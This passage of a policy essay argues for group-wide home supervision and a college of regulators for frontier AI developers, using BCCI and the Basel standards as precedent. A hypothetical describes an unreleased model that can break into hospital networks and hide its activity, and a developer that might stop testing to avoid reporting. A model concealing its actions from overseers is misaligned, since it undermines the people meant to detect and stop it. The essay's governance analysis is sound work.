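A rule that counts the whole corporate group determines which companies have duties, but it does not give a regulator power over companies abroad. Since only the parent can direct every company in the group, the parent's home country would be best placed to regulate the group. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States.

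### Consolidated supervision and a college

Bank regulators reached a similar conclusion after BCCI collapsed. The group had its two main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, ran its business from London and operated in more than 60 countries. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did little banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed, and the Bank of England treated BCCI as a foreign bank. BCCI also split its accounts between two auditors for many years, so nobody could see the full accounts.

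Supervisors from several countries formed a "college" in 1988 to compare what they knew about BCCI, but none took charge of the group. In spring 1990, BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England that they had found evidence of fraud. According to *The Regulators*, the Bank then withheld information from the US Federal Reserve, which delayed the Fed's full investigation by about eight months. The authorities closed BCCI in July 1991. In a parliamentary debate, the MP Terence Higgins said everyone now accepted that BCCI should have had "a single lead regulator" (House of Commons, 1992).

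BCCI shows that several supervisors can be slower than one if each thinks the problem belongs to another, so Ireland's record is not enough evidence that adding supervisors would speed up enforcement. But the BCCI case also supports leaving some power outside the lead supervisor's control. The Senate report credits Robert Morgenthau, a local prosecutor in Manhattan, with forcing the regulators to act.

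The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) made one home authority responsible for each group. That authority must receive information on the group's worldwide business, check it, and be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision. A bank needs consent from both its home authority and the host country before opening an office abroad. A host country that thinks the home authority is inadequate can refuse entry or supervise the local office itself.

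For frontier AI, the home authority would be in the parent company's country. It would see the whole group's test results and could send examiners to any of the group's offices. Regulators from the EU, Britain and other large markets would form the college, receive the same reports and keep their own powers to refuse a release. The home authority could also require a developer to simplify its structure if nobody could tell which company controlled a model.

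The United States has no such authority yet. The AI Safety Board in the Senate bill that Mills describes could become one if Congress passed the bill. For now, the advocacy group ARI (2026) writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government has real influence over releases, but foreign regulators can hardly rely on a process whose criteria they do not know.

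European regulators could use the Basel method and admit models only from developers with an adequate home supervisor. That would put pressure on Washington, but European businesses would lose access to the best models if the pressure failed. The milder option, supervising only the Dublin company, would work only if the parent let European officials examine the model in California. The Commission can already demand this access for models covered by the AI Act.

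The banking reform did not succeed immediately either. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, judged that the new rules did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps for banks to exploit. Supervisors kept working on the rules, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed a further set of proposals from 1996, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. AI regulators have a modest starting point in an international network on evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the EU, the United States and Britain. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared testing methods, but that work falls far short of joint supervision.

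### A dangerous model at Larch AI

Suppose a developer called Larch trains its models in San Francisco, tests them in London and sells them in Europe through Dublin. The London team finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks and hide what it is doing. The model has not escaped or hurt anyone. Larch's managers want to keep testing it and start using it for their own research.

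Under the present rules, perhaps nobody outside Larch would hear of this for weeks. California would receive a summary of the risks from internal use on the next regular reporting date, and whether the AI Act applies to the tests is disputed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of substantive enforcement"), reports that the European legislator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The article also describes a new confidential whistleblower channel, so a worried tester could tell the AI Office that evening.

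The table assumes that lawmakers adopt each reform alone and leave the other rules as they are.

| Reform | Who learns of the model, and how soon | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Central EU agency | The agency, when Larch or a whistleblower tells it. No fixed time | The agency could keep the model off the EU market. It could not stop the tests in London or San Francisco |
| Deadlines for the regulator | Nobody learns sooner, because the deadlines start only when the regulator has a case | The same authorities as now, but with less time to hesitate |
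| Competence fixed at the time of the conduct | Nobody learns sooner | The same authorities as now. Larch could not end a national case by moving its Dublin office |
| Regulation of the whole group | The group's regulator, at the next regular report or when Larch decides to use the model internally. With quarterly reports, up to three months | Nobody new if the law requires only disclosure. With a power to give orders, the regulator could stop the work through the parent |
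| Home supervisor and college | The home supervisor, within days if it has examiners at Larch. The EU and Britain, when it tells them | The home supervisor, if the law lets it halt tests. The EU and Britain could refuse a release in their own markets |

The European reforms would not give anyone power over the model in San Francisco. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), reports that in September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls. Even a recall would leave Larch free to use the model in California.

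A home supervisor would have the best chance of stopping the work, but other countries would then depend on it to be open with them. The US government might want to use a model that can break into networks, or keep it secret. It could withhold the model's existence from the college, much as the Bank of England withheld what it knew about BCCI.

A deadline for the developer would help more here than a deadline for the regulator. The rules could require Larch's parent to report such a finding to the home supervisor and the college at the same time, within 72 hours, so Brussels and London would know by Thursday. New York's law will also set a 72-hour limit, but only for "critical safety incidents", which may not include a contained model that has harmed nobody.

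Such a duty could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties in their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law can have this effect if it applies only to models with such properties, because a developer that finds none has no duties. The law would therefore also have to require regular tests and let examiners repeat some of them. Otherwise Larch could meet its 72-hour deadline by telling the London team to stop testing for break-ins.
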